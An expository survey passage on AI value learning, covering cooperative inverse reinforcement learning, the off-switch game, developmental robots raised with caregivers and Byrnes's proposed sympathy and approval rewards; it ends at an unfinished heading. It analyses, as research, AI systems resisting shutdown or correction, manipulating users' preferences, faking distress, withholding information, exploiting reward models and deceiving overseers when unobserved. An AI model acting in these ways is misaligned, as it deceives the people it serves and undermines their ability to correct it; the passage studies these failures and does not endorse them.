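Games like this are usually very hard to solve because the grandmother has to consider what the robot believes, the robot has to consider what she thinks it believes, and so on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this problem by imagining a coordinator who does not know θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the grandmother a rule, such as "prepare tomatoes if you want soup and bread if you want a sandwich".

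The game then becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem for a single planner who cannot see the whole state. Each hidden state is a pair (s, θ), so there are |S| × |Θ| of them. Because θ is the only part it cannot observe, the robot can act optimally using just the current state and its belief about θ, without remembering the full history.

With four possible actions and five possible recipes, the planner still has to consider 4⁵, or 1,024, rules for the person, each combined with four robot actions. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to discard nearly all of these rules. The program plans backwards from the end of the game, so it has already computed how the robot will respond to each of the person's possible actions. It can therefore compute her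 best action for each θ directly, leaving only the robot's four actions to compare. On a cooking task with three recipes, this cut the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four recipes, the older method ran out of memory.

The solution assumes that the two players can agree on a plan before they start. A grandmother and a newly delivered robot have no such agreement, so the robot has to guess how she will behave.

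### Why an expert can be a poor teacher

In an example from the original paper, a person makes two office supplies while a robot watches. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she thought only of her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expected this would infer that θ was below 0.5, take the average of that range, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gets 0.02 less from her own turn, but the robot infers that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

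Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared the two kinds of demonstration on a simulated map, using 500 randomly chosen reward functions. In one example, the expert went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A demonstration designed to teach visited both rewarding areas. Robots that learned from the teaching demonstrations did better afterwards. They did best when they allowed for some mistakes by the person, because many different reward functions can make the same path optimal.

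### A robot that expects to be taught

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) gave the robot a more realistic model of its teacher. In this model, the person chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the reward the pair can expect after that action, given the robot's current beliefs, and β measures how reliably she picks the best option. Because the robot's mistaken beliefs lower Q, she tends to choose actions that correct them. The robot's model of her includes this tendency, so it interprets her actions as partly meant for it. Natural pedagogy makes a similar claim about infants.

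In one of their examples, the person wants soup, but the robot thinks she wants salad. She does nothing for a turn. A robot that assumes she is ignoring it learns too little from this and fails to make soup. A robot that expects her to teach it infers that she would have added spinach if she wanted salad, so it switches to soup.

With four recipes and a fairly reliable person (β = 5), the pair made the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% when the person did not teach and the robot did not expect teaching. With a very erratic person (β = 1), the figures were 29% and 24%.

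Signals also need a shared convention. If the grandmother can press a red or a blue button, the obvious convention is that the red one means the red bowl. The opposite convention works just as well if she and the robot both follow it, so there is no mathematical reason to prefer either. People usually choose the obvious one, so a robot would need to know what people find obvious.

Malik and colleagues tested what happens when the robot is wrong about how a person will behave. Simulated people who taught got the right meal more than 90% of the time on average, even if they sometimes made mistakes. People who did not teach succeeded about 70% of the time if they were otherwise rational and about 40% if they were not. The robot's expectations mattered less. When the person taught, a robot that expected a rational person who was not teaching did as well as one that expected to be taught. This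 suggests that much of the benefit comes from the person.

It is less clear whether real people teach robots this way. In a pilot study by the same team, 12 people cooked on a computer with both kinds of robot. Ten preferred the robot that expected teaching, but it was clearly more successful than the other only in the hardest task, which had five recipes. The researchers had told participants which robot was a "student" that expected to be taught, which could have influenced their ratings. Many participants said they behaved much the same with both robots.

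### From recipes to houses and conversations

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with a handful in cooking tasks. A player builds a house from a plan that the assistant cannot see, and both receive a reward of 1 for each correct change and −1 for each wrong one.

A standard reinforcement learning program placed mostly wrong blocks early in training, so it learned to do almost nothing. Its best version built only 7% of the house. AssistanceZero instead trains a network to predict both the plan and the player's next action, and uses these predictions to search through possible moves, much as chess programs do. It built 27% of the house and reduced the simulated player's building actions from about 200 to 158.

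The assistant also needed a good simulated player to practise with. Programs that learned to build by maximizing reward worked much faster than people. Programs that copied recordings of five people were too slow, because their small errors added up. A program that combined copying with planning came closest to human play. When real people then played with the finished assistant, they rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for the human expert. If a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often removed the other misplaced ones.

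This is good evidence that assistance games can work at scale, but during training the program had the plan and could check every block against it. Nobody has a plan like that for a good life or even a good meal. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using written descriptions of tasks, with one model playing the user and another judging whether the assistant completed the task. The judge would stand in for the user's real goals, and the assistant could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, as today's chatbots do with the reward models used to train them.

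A language model can also use the theory to decide when to ask a question, without further training. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the grandmother wants tea and a 40% chance that she wants coffee. The right drink is worth 10 and the wrong one 0, so making tea is worth 6 on average. Asking first is worth 10 minus a penalty for bothering her. If the penalty is 1, asking is worth 9, and the robot should ask. But if she can exchange the wrong drink for the right one, with a penalty of 2, making tea is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8, or 9.2, and the robot should make it without asking.

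*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a procedure for this kind of calculation. In a simulated household where users had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk, the best version satisfied 56–59% of those preferences. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. On a separate test, ordinary reasoning models rarely asked anything when they spent more effort on reasoning. The users in these experiments were also language models, and the procedure looks only one question ahead.

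In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied a person and an assistant who learn to work together over many rounds. Their algorithms guarantee that the average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best pair of fixed policies would have earned. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held assumption about computation is false. Their assistant sees the reward after each round, so it has more information than the robot in the original game.

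### The off switch

A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot fetch coffee when it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether uncertainty about the goal would change this. Their robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the person its plan and let her decide.

Suppose the robot is thinking of clearing out the grandmother's freezer. It thinks there is a 60% chance that this is worth +10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10, because she was saving the food. Acting at once is worth

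0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot asks and she always decides correctly, she will allow only the good clear-outs, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6. If she decides wrongly with probability ε, asking is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.4 × 10 × ε = 6 − 10ε

This is more than 2 whenever ε is below 0.4. The robot therefore lets her decide even if she is wrong a third of the time. It would still protect its switch from lightning, because a lightning strike is unrelated to whether the clear-out is a good idea.

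Now suppose the robot is 99% sure that she wants the freezer cleared. Acting is worth 9.8 and asking is worth 9.9 − 10ε, so it asks only if she errs less than 1% of the time. When a wrong clear-out is as bad as a right one is good, the robot defers only to someone it thinks is less likely to be wrong than it is. If a wrong clear-out is worth −100 instead of −10, the threshold rises to about 9%, because clearing the freezer wrongly is then much worse than failing to clear it when she wants it cleared.

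Sometimes a robot should refuse to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. They also point out that a designer cannot make a robot safe just by making it very unsure, because it would then be of little use. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any beliefs the robot might hold and any pattern of human error.

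The result also depends on the person being the robot's only source of information. If the grandmother is wrong 10% of the time, asking her is worth 5. If the robot could disable its switch and learn what she wants from her shopping lists with a 1% chance of error, that would be worth 5.9, so it would do that instead. Asking must also be little burden to her. At her 10% error rate, the robot would stop asking if the burden of each question were greater than 3.

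### When the robot misunderstands her

A robot with a wrong model of a person can become confident about the wrong goal, which is dangerous. Suppose the robot thinks the grandmother is equally likely to care mainly about health or mainly about custom. It assumes she knows that rinsing raw chicken spreads bacteria, so it expects her to rinse chicken 5% of the time if she cares about health and 95% of the time if she cares about custom. After seeing her rinse one chicken, it is 95% sure that she cares about custom. In fact, she rinses it because she thinks it is healthier. A robot that allowed for this belief would expect her to rinse the chicken in either case, so it would learn nothing about her values from seeing her do it.

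*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a similar objection by the researcher Carey, who argues that a robot with wrong assumptions about a person's rationality or values can resist correction even in a CIRL game. Defenders of CIRL can reply that better models of people, such as the simulated Minecraft player, are possible. But that model only had to predict how people stack blocks, and a household robot would also have to predict what its owner falsely believes.

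Another reply is to keep the off switch separate from the robot's guesses about her goals. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models a shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the task. The robot would then not need to judge whether she was right to press it. The designer would still have to decide who may press it, because otherwise the toddler could stop the car on a motorway.

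Even a correct model of the person may not be enough, because different goals can produce the same behaviour. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) shows how this can make a robot impossible to correct. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more. The person wants one of two shapes. The first needs both new blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. She will put her block at the side if she wants the first shape, but she might put it in either place if she wants the second.

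Suppose the robot starts with a 25% belief in the first shape. When she puts a block at the side, a robot that thinks she is ignoring it raises this belief to

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × ½) = 0.4

The robot still assigns the second shape a higher probability, so it puts its block on top. If she had put her own block on top, the robot would have been certain that she wanted the second shape. She therefore cannot get the first shape if the robot's initial probability that she wants it is below one third.

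A robot that expects to be taught avoids this. It reasons that someone who wanted the second shape would have put her block on top, where it would leave no doubt, so a block at the side must mean the first shape. Lazarski and Fisac prove that one step is enough if each goal has its own signal, signalling has no downside for the person, and both players are almost perfectly rational. Many goals do not meet these conditions. For example, a person with four possible actions cannot give a separate signal for each of five meals in one step. A grandmother who cooks because she loves her family may also behave exactly like one who cooks to be thanked, as long as her family thanks her.

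The robot does worse if its list of possible goals leaves out the real one. Bayes' rule multiplies each goal's starting probability by the evidence, so a goal that starts at zero stays at zero. Suppose the robot thinks the grandmother wants her cooking to be either quick or cheap, but she is slowly making an expensive stew because her late husband loved it. If each of her actions has a 2% probability under one goal and 1% under the other, the robot is more than 99% sure of the first goal after seven actions. Both goals explain her actions poorly, but the robot is now so confident that it would defer to her only if she were almost never wrong.

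An engineer can add a hypothesis that the person wants something not on the list. If each of her actions has a probability of 10% under this hypothesis, it becomes the most likely explanation after three actions, even from a starting probability of 1%. The robot could then detect that it does not understand her and ask. The language-model assistants of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues can also suggest new goals in ordinary words during a conversation, so they are less likely to miss the real goal, though they can only suggest goals that the model can generate.

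### When the robot can change what she wants

In the original game, θ never changes, but real preferences do, and a robot could influence them. Suppose the grandmother loves stew, which the robot gets right half the time, but it could persuade her to prefer toast, which it always gets right. If satisfying whatever she prefers at the time is worth 10, cooking stew is worth 5 on average, while persuading her to prefer toast and then making it is worth 10.

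The designer could remove this incentive by scoring the robot on what the person wanted at the start. But then the robot would keep making salty stew after she had sensibly decided to follow her doctor's advice. To avoid both problems, someone would have to define which influences on her preferences are legitimate, and the CIRL game contains no such definition. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let preferences change from round to round, but only in a sequence that does not depend on what the players do. They prove fundamental limits on learning to assist someone whose preferences can depend on what happened in earlier rounds.

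A small change to the reward can also create a bad incentive. To make learning easier, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding one of their Minecraft assistants only for the blocks it placed itself. They warn that such an assistant might learn to stop the player from building so that it could place the blocks instead.

### When one of them knows more

The off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant to the decision. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each player see only part of the situation. In their example, a person wants to delete some files, and she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the deletion program is the old type or the new type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these values:

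| | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she should say no on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and yes on version 2.0, where it is +2. The expected payoff is then (−1 + 5)/4, or 1. The best plan is for the assistant to run old programs without asking and ask about new ones. She then knows that any question is about a new program, and says yes only on version 2.0. This plan has an expected payoff of (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 1.75. An assistant that shares a person's goals exactly will therefore sometimes act without asking, even if that person is perfectly rational.

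If the assistant could tell her which program it had, it could always let her decide, and the expected value would rise to 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that partial improvements can make the best assistant defer less often. In some games, this happens when the person is given more information or when the assistant can send her a slightly longer message. They also find that a person who ignores what the assistant's questions reveal can do worse when she knows more, which could give an assistant a reason to withhold information from her.

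The household robot knows about bacteria and the grandmother does not, but she knows which guests are coming and what they like. If the robot can explain the bacteria and she believes it, she can make the decision about the chicken herself. If she doesn't, then under the theory the decision should go to whichever of them has the better information, and the robot may misjudge which one that is.

### The child's task is harder

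A CIRL robot starts with the aim of serving a particular person and only has to learn what she wants. A toddler at the stove has no such aim. The child wants to touch the stove and to have the parent's approval, and has to learn the parent's rule and somehow come to care about it.

A CIRL robot does not have the problem of the empty kitchen because its aim is built in. A parent's frown is evidence about what the parent wants, and that evidence is just as good after the parent leaves. The robot does not need an internal reward to replace the parent's approval. Like the learner that treats praise as information, it has no reason to seek praise for its own sake.

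But a designer has to put that aim into the machine, and the game does not specify how. The game also gives the robot the person's actions already labelled as hers. A real robot would have to tell the grandmother from her visitors, and work out whether she was frowning at the stove or at the spoon, before it could update its beliefs about θ. If it mistook an impostor for her, it would serve the impostor instead. An infant's attraction to faces and habit of following gaze help with these tasks, so a CIRL robot would need something similar.

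Children also end up with values of their own. A child who learned honesty from a parent may later refuse to help that parent cheat a neighbour. A CIRL robot would help its owner cheat if she really wanted to, because its only goal is to serve her. Many people would want the robot to care about honesty even when its owner does not, though it should not want coffee just because she does.

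## Robots and simulated infants raised with a caregiver

Some roboticists have built machines that start out more like the toddler than the CIRL robot does. In their field, developmental robotics, researchers try to let a robot's abilities grow through experience instead of programming each one. They give the robot a body to learn with, a curriculum that gets harder as it improves, and usually a real or simulated person to learn from. *SEDRo* (Pothula, Mondol and colleagues, 2020) quotes Alan Turing's 1950 suggestion that programmers simulate a child's mind rather than an adult's.

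### Kismet

In the late 1990s Cynthia Breazeal, a computer scientist at MIT, built Kismet, a robot head with cameras for eyes and movable eyebrows, ears, eyelids and mouth. Time's *The Machine Nurturer* lists Kismet's three drives as social, stimulation and fatigue. Each drive is a number that should stay near the middle of its range.

Breazeal (1998), in *Regulating Human-Robot Interaction using “emotions”, “drives” and facial expressions*, describes the social drive as a number that rises when nobody is there. At the high end, which Breazeal labels "lonely", the robot acts to bring people face to face with it. If a person overstimulates the robot, the number falls to the "asocial" end and the robot acts to break off contact. The drives also control the robot's facial expressions, so a person can see what it lacks.

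In *Infant-like Social Interactions between a Robot and a Human Caretaker*, Breazeal and Scassellati compare this with a mother who plays more energetically when her baby looks bored. The mother treats the baby's cries and smiles as messages before the baby means anything by them. Because she responds consistently, the baby gradually learns what response each one brings. Breazeal wanted Kismet to learn the effects of its own expressions in the same way.

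The 1998 paper describes the robot's task as learning to "manipulate the caretaker" so that its drives are satisfied. It leaves the learning to later papers, and Discover (1998) reported that Kismet "isn't really learning yet". Such drives would give a robot a reason to learn whatever keeps people close, such as looking sad if that made them stay longer.

### Robots that call for comfort

Lola Cañamero and colleagues based their robots on attachment theory, in which a parent is a secure base that a child explores from and returns to when upset. *From Imprinting to Adaptation* (Blanchard and Cañamero, 2005) describes a robot that imprints on a caregiver but can adapt afterwards, guided by "distress" and "comfort".

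In a later experiment, Hiolle, Cañamero and colleagues (2012), in *Eliciting caregiving behaviour in dyadic human-robot attachment-like interactions*, put a Sony AIBO robot dog on a play mat with toys. The robot computes its arousal as

A = (surprise + adjustment)/2

Surprise is the gap between what the robot's sensors detect and what its memory recalls. Adjustment is how much a second network has to change to categorize what the robot sees. The program averages arousal over time to smooth out brief jumps. When arousal is low, the robot turns to find something new, and when it is moderate, the robot stays still and learns. The robot barks when arousal suddenly peaks, and if arousal stays high, it moves its head to look for a face. Seeing a face or being stroked lowers its arousal.

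In ten ten-minute runs, an experimenter answered every call the robot made. In ten other runs, the experimenter stroked the robot a few times at the start and then ignored it. The robot's surprise averaged 0.35 with the attentive caregiver and 0.65 with the inattentive one, so it remembered the mat better when someone answered its calls.

This is weaker evidence for comfort than it seems. The robot was not looking at the toys while it searched for a face, and its networks learn slowly, from repeated views. Hiolle and colleagues acknowledge that the searching harmed learning somewhat and that a faster learning method would not have produced the result. They did not test a robot that never called, and such a robot might have done just as well alone.

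They also took two versions of the robot to the London Science Museum, where 21 adults spent three minutes with each. Comfort faded by 5% per time step in the "needy" version and by 0.5% in the "independent" version, so it halved after about 14 and 138 steps respectively. Visitors rated their enjoyment of the needy robot at 3.9 out of 5, compared with 2.7 for the independent one, and said they were more willing to help it, but they did not touch it reliably more often. The needy robot also reacted faster to visitors' actions, which may be why they enjoyed it more.

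A company could make a robot more popular by changing a few numbers so that the robot's comfort wears off sooner. Owners would then spend their time meeting a need that the company had created.

*Arousal regulation and affective adaptation to human responsiveness* (2014), by the same group, repeated the comparison with a humanoid Nao robot that stepped sideways along a table of coloured objects. A program played the caregiver and answered every call after one second. With few objects on the table, both versions explored at about the same pace. With more objects, the independent robot covered the route in 140 seconds and the needy one in 170. The paper concludes that the independent robot explored more and the needy one learned more. But its evidence for learning is how long the robot stayed in front of objects and how its arousal changed, with no separate test of what it had learned.

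A third version adjusted its settings to its caregiver, moving towards the needy version when its calls brought comfort and towards the independent one when nobody answered. This would suit an owner who wants to be left alone, but a caregiver who answered every call would get more calls. By contrast, attachment researchers report that infants with consistently responsive parents explore most freely.

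Neither the AIBO nor the Nao could perceive approval. Their face detectors gave the same signal for a smile and a scowl, so an owner who leaned over the robot and scowled to warn it would have calmed it instead.

### Simulated infants

Simulated infants can spend millions of time steps with a caregiver, more than any human experimenter could provide. Doyle, Shader and colleagues (2023), in *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents*, put an infant with two jointed arms in a room with a pink ball, a green ball and a scripted caregiver. The caregiver watches until the infant points at something, which means facing it with an arm held straight out for five time steps. The caregiver rolls the pink ball to the infant if the infant points at it, keeps throwing the green ball around the room if the infant points at that, and starts a game of hide-and-seek if the infant points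 at the caregiver.

The infant's only reward is for curiosity, and the researchers compared several versions of this reward. One rewards prediction errors, like the reward that led simulated agents to imprint. Another uses ten networks that each predict what will happen next, and gives a larger reward when their predictions differ more. A third rewards novelty, and two others reward recent improvement in the infant's predictions.

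| Reward | Episodes in which the infant got the caregiver to play |
|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 39% |
| Prediction error | 73% |
| Disagreement between networks | 87% |
| Novelty | 91% |
| Improvement (two versions) | 42% and 14% |

The infant rewarded for prediction errors often got the caregiver to roll the pink ball, then spent most of its time knocking the ball back and forth between its own arms. The ball's movement stayed hard to predict, so the infant kept being rewarded.

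Using the disagreement reward, Doyle and colleagues then varied how often the caregiver responded to pointing, from 1% to 99% of episodes. Infants with responsive caregivers became much better at predicting the balls and the caregiver in lively scenes, and only slightly worse at predicting them in quiet ones. Infants whose caregivers rarely responded mostly explored their own bodies.

An attentive caregiver can evidently help a learner that has no social drive. But the simulated infant points because pointing makes things happen, so it has no reason to learn what the caregiver wants. The caregiver also follows a script, so it has no wants for the infant to learn.

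*Simulating Infant’s Decision Tradeoffs Between Attachment and Exploration Using Reinforcement Learning Models* (Zhou, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) gives its simulated infant a reward for comfort. The infant moves along a line of ten cells, with the caregiver fixed at cell 0. A happy infant receives a reward of 0.1 per step in cell 1, rising to 0.9 in cell 9, but the risk of becoming upset also rises with distance. An upset infant receives −0.3 per step away from the caregiver and has a 4% chance per step of calming down by itself. If it is still upset when it reaches cell 0, the caregiver can comfort it (a reward of 1, and it becomes happy), ignore it (0) or punish it (−1).

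The researchers compared three caregivers, with these results:

- **Always comforts.** The infant learned to travel back and forth between the caregiver and about cell 6, much as a securely attached child explores and returns.
- **Always punishes.** The infant stayed around cell 8 and was upset most of the time, which resembles avoidant attachment.
- **Comforts half the time and otherwise ignores.** The researchers expected a clingy infant that explored little, as in resistant attachment. It behaved much like the first one instead.

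The punished infant could earn little anywhere. If the risk of becoming upset in cell 8 is 8% per step, an infant that stays there is upset two thirds of the time. It earns about 0.8 × ⅓ − 0.3 × ⅔, or 0.07 per step, which is still better than being punished.

The third result probably reflects how mild the inconsistency was. An infant that waits beside a caregiver who responds half the time gets comfort after two steps on average, instead of one. The extra step hardly matters after a walk of six cells, while a real parent may be unresponsive for a whole afternoon. Zhou and colleagues suggest that temperament may matter too, or that resistant infants find inconsistency itself rewarding.

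The reward is also flawed because the infant gets more of it by becoming upset near its caregiver than by staying calm there. The infant is rewarded for comfort only when it is upset, so if it becomes upset one cell away, it loses about 0.3 on the way back and then gains 1. This infant cannot choose to be upset, but a robot that could fake distress would have a reason to do so.

### Nurseries for testing

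Most of these projects built their own small environment, which makes their results hard to compare. SEDRo is meant to be a shared one. It simulates life from the womb to the first birthday, in a body with 2,110 touch sensors and 53 motors. The infant sees nothing before birth and is short-sighted for the first three months after, and its muscles strengthen with age, so it can master a few signals before it has to handle them all.

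A mother character, animated from recordings of actors, talks on a schedule or responds when the infant coos or touches a toy. The environment gives no rewards. If the infant eats, it receives a number for how full its stomach is, and the learning program has to assign a reward value to that fullness.

Pothula and colleagues planned to assess learners with experiments from developmental psychology. One tests whether the learner sees a rod moving behind a box as a single object, as babies start to do at about four months. They had built only a first version of the tests and reported no results from any learner. The mother could not hold a conversation, so they did not expect the environment to support language beyond a few words.

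In *The SocialAI School*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2023) tested learners in a simpler world, where an agent on a grid has to find a hidden apple with help from a scripted character, the peer. In one task the peer points to the right object. A reinforcement learner succeeded 95.2% of the time with the kinds of objects it had trained on. When the peer pointed to one of two doors, the learner succeeded 45.2% of the time, no better than guessing, although it had already learned to open doors when alone. It had learned how to respond when the peer pointed at a box or a lever, but it had not learned to treat pointing as a general cue to the right object.

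The agent also failed a joint attention task, in which the peer gave useful clues only after the agent had made contact with it, and random ones otherwise. The agent could not tell useful clues from random ones well enough to find the apple. In an imitation task, the peer showed how to use an object the agent had never seen, but the agent could not learn from the demonstration. Practising one role in a joint task helps children learn their partner's role, but it did not help the agent.

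Changing the training tasks helped more. Agents that had to make eye contact, ask for help and then follow spoken hints learned nothing useful when they started with the full task. They learned it when they began with easier versions, and they learned faster when the peer simply fetched the apple in the easiest version.

In the language models' simpler test, the peer named the colour of the box with the apple. After five worked examples, GPT-4 opened the right box in 15 of 20 trials, and none of the other five models did so in more than five. When the examples used other objects, such as levers, GPT-4 fell to 11 of 20, about what it would get by guessing. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform. Kovač and colleagues did not report language-model results for joint attention or imitation.

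### Deciding when to ask

In socially guided learning, a robot practises by itself with guidance from a person. Some robots also detect when they need that guidance. The 2014 Nao paper describes navigation robots, built by Hasson, Gaussier and others, that track their own successes and failures. Repeated failure raises a number the researchers call frustration, and the robot signals for help when that number gets too high. This helps the robot detect when it is stuck and get past the obstacle.

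A person learns more from a call like this than from a lonely face, because the robot calls when its own efforts have failed. But it calls regardless of what the person is doing. The language-model assistants discussed earlier also take into account how much a question would bother the person.

Teachers may also have to adapt. According to Kovač and colleagues, people have taught robots with instructions, demonstrations, corrections and stories, but a 2016 review found that researchers usually fix the form of the lesson in advance, and an untrained person may not know that form. Hiolle and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that avoided this problem by using the timing of people's ordinary responses. A Nao robot played a mirroring game with adults and treated a steady rhythm as a sign of success and a break in the rhythm as a sign of failure. Adults who believed the robot had childlike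 abilities timed their responses in a way that taught it the right moves, apparently without intending to.

### What the researchers measured

None of these ten projects tested whether a learner had acquired a value or a norm. The SocialAI School, the navigation robots and the mirroring game measured skill. Experiments with the AIBO, the Nao and Doyle and colleagues' infant tested exploration, memory or prediction, and the museum visitors also rated how much they enjoyed themselves. The Kismet experiments were about keeping an interaction at the right intensity. The imprinting robot and Zhou and colleagues' infant modeled attachment itself, and SEDRo had no learner yet.

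The mirroring game came closest to teaching values, because people's responses showed the robot whether it was right or wrong. Caregivers in the other projects, whether people or programs, mostly supplied comfort, play or clues. Even the simulated parent that punished its infant did so because the infant came back upset, so the infant had no rule to learn.

A test of norms would be fairly easy to build. In the room with the two balls, the caregiver could shake its head whenever the infant reached for the green one, then leave. The researchers could then count how often the infant touched the green ball, as Kochanska and colleagues did with toys on a shelf. The learner with an ISR model passed a simple version of this test by continuing to walk to its square after the caregiver left. One SocialAI task instead rewards the agent for eating the apple while the peer cannot see, which the agent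 partly learned to do.

These designs would cause problems in a home. The AIBO learned less well when nobody responded to it, because it stopped to search for a face. Kismet's social drive keeps growing in an empty room, so a robot with such a drive might follow its owner around the house instead of doing its chores. Any robot that gets comfort or play by calling also has a reason to call more than it needs to.

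Experiments with scripted caregivers don't show the harm an agent could do by calling on its caregiver too often. The caregiver in the room with the balls never gets tired of throwing them, and the comforting parent on the line never suspects a false alarm. A human grandmother whose robot called her ten times a night would soon be exhausted, or would stop answering even when something was wrong.

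People can also be misled about what a robot needs. Breazeal and Scassellati, in *How to build robots that make friends and influence people*, write that their robot "exploits natural human social tendencies" to convey that it has beliefs and desires. Engineers could give a simulated caregiver limited energy and a memory for false alarms, so that it would stop answering an infant that called without need. The infant would learn to call less often, but it would have no reason to care that the caregiver was tired.

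## Building sympathy and approval rewards into future AI

A robot would have a reason to let the grandmother sleep if thinking she was tired lowered its own reward. Byrnes calls this Sympathy Reward. It is positive when the learner thinks a friend is feeling pleasure and negative when it thinks the friend is suffering. Approval Reward works the same way when the friend is also thinking about the learner, so the learner comes to want its friends to like it and what it does. Byrnes thinks these two rewards produce much of human kindness and norm-following, and he wants to know whether programmers could build something like them into a machine.

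### The machine Byrnes has in mind

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* assumes that somebody has worked out how the human cortex produces intelligence and copied it in software. The machine learns by reinforcement throughout its life. It builds a model of the world, predicts how rewarding each plan would be and acts on the plans that look best. Its programmers can write any reward function they like. The paper also assumes that the machine is already powerful, that it lies or cheats whenever that brings more reward, and that other groups are at most a year or two from building their own.

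In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes argues that such a machine would have no Approval Reward unless its programmers wrote one. Language models often act as if they had it because they imitate people. But Byrnes does not expect language models to match people at everything, because he thinks imitation cannot take them far beyond what people already know. That view has become harder to defend since a reader of one of his 2026 posts pointed out that GPT-5.4 Pro, a language model, had solved an open problem in mathematics. If language models remain the most capable AI systems, the proposal matters less, because they learn human norms from text before anyone rewards them.

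### Rewards that respond to thoughts

Most reward functions in AI respond to events, such as reaching a square, whereas Byrnes's two rewards respond to what the learner is thinking. *Social drives 1* (2025) illustrates the difference with the example of a spider. A genome can specify a detector for a large spider in view, but not one for a spider that has crawled behind the sofa. If only the sight of the spider were unpleasant, people would feel better as soon as they closed their eyes. Byrnes thinks the brain's reward function contains a learned predictor, which picks up the resemblance between seeing the spider and knowing it is behind the sofa, and makes both unpleasant.

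A child alone in the kitchen can feel bad at the thought of a parent's disapproval. The ISR model also supplies reward when the caregiver is absent, but it scores the learner's actions. A reward that responds to thoughts can make a plan feel bad before the learner acts on it.

Byrnes attributes both rewards to a single circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem, though he admits that scientists have not yet identified the groups of neurons he proposes. The circuit also has a setting for whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. The rewards reverse with an enemy, so people enjoy the enemy's suffering and pick fights. Byrnes would permanently set a machine to "friend", but he worries that a machine without spite might be worse at simulating the feelings of people who have it.

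### Why sympathy needs approval

A robot with only Sympathy Reward would try to give the grandmother as much pleasure as possible. It would choose a heroin drip over good soup because the drip would give her more pleasure. Byrnes expects a powerful machine of this kind to strap everybody to tables with heroin drips, or to replace people with matter arranged to feel pleasure. He thinks people have a weak form of the same urge, for instance when they wish they could slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink. In his view, they mostly resist because Approval Reward makes it unpleasant to be somebody who does that.

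In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes describes how wanting approval can turn into pride. Impressing a friend is rewarding, and imagining that the friend is impressed is rewarding too, though less so. Imagining is quick and easy, so people do it constantly. Byrnes would not be surprised if some people did it 10,000 times a day. A person whose friends admire honesty feels a little pleasure at each honest act, even when alone, and comes to see honesty as part of who they are.

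A programmer could not get this result by secretly pressing a reward button whenever a robot followed the rules. According to Byrnes, the robot would learn to want people to notice it following the rules, and would break them when nobody was looking.

*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) gives the example of Alex, who greatly admires Hugh. Hugh prizes honesty. Alex could trick Hugh into thinking that Alex is honest, and Hugh would be pleased if the trick worked. But Alex has to choose a plan now, and as he chooses, he imagines Hugh being appalled by the trick.

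Alex's plan p can be scored by Hugh's opinion once Alex has carried it out, H_after(p), or by the opinion Hugh would have of it today if he knew all about it, H_now(p). A successful trick might score +10 on H_after and −10 on H_now. Owning up to a mistake might score −2 on H_after, because Hugh is annoyed, and +5 on H_now. Given these scores, an agent that maximizes H_after deceives Hugh, while one that maximizes H_now owns up. In the 2010s, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed machines that maximize H_now, and Byrnes offers pride as evidence that a mind can work this way.

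However, Alex has access only to his own idea of Hugh, not to the real H_now. One commenter objected that if imagined approval drifts away from what is good, nothing corrects it. Byrnes replied that the post contained no plan for making AI safe. He wanted only to show that brains can do this, so that engineers could study how.

### What programmers would have to build

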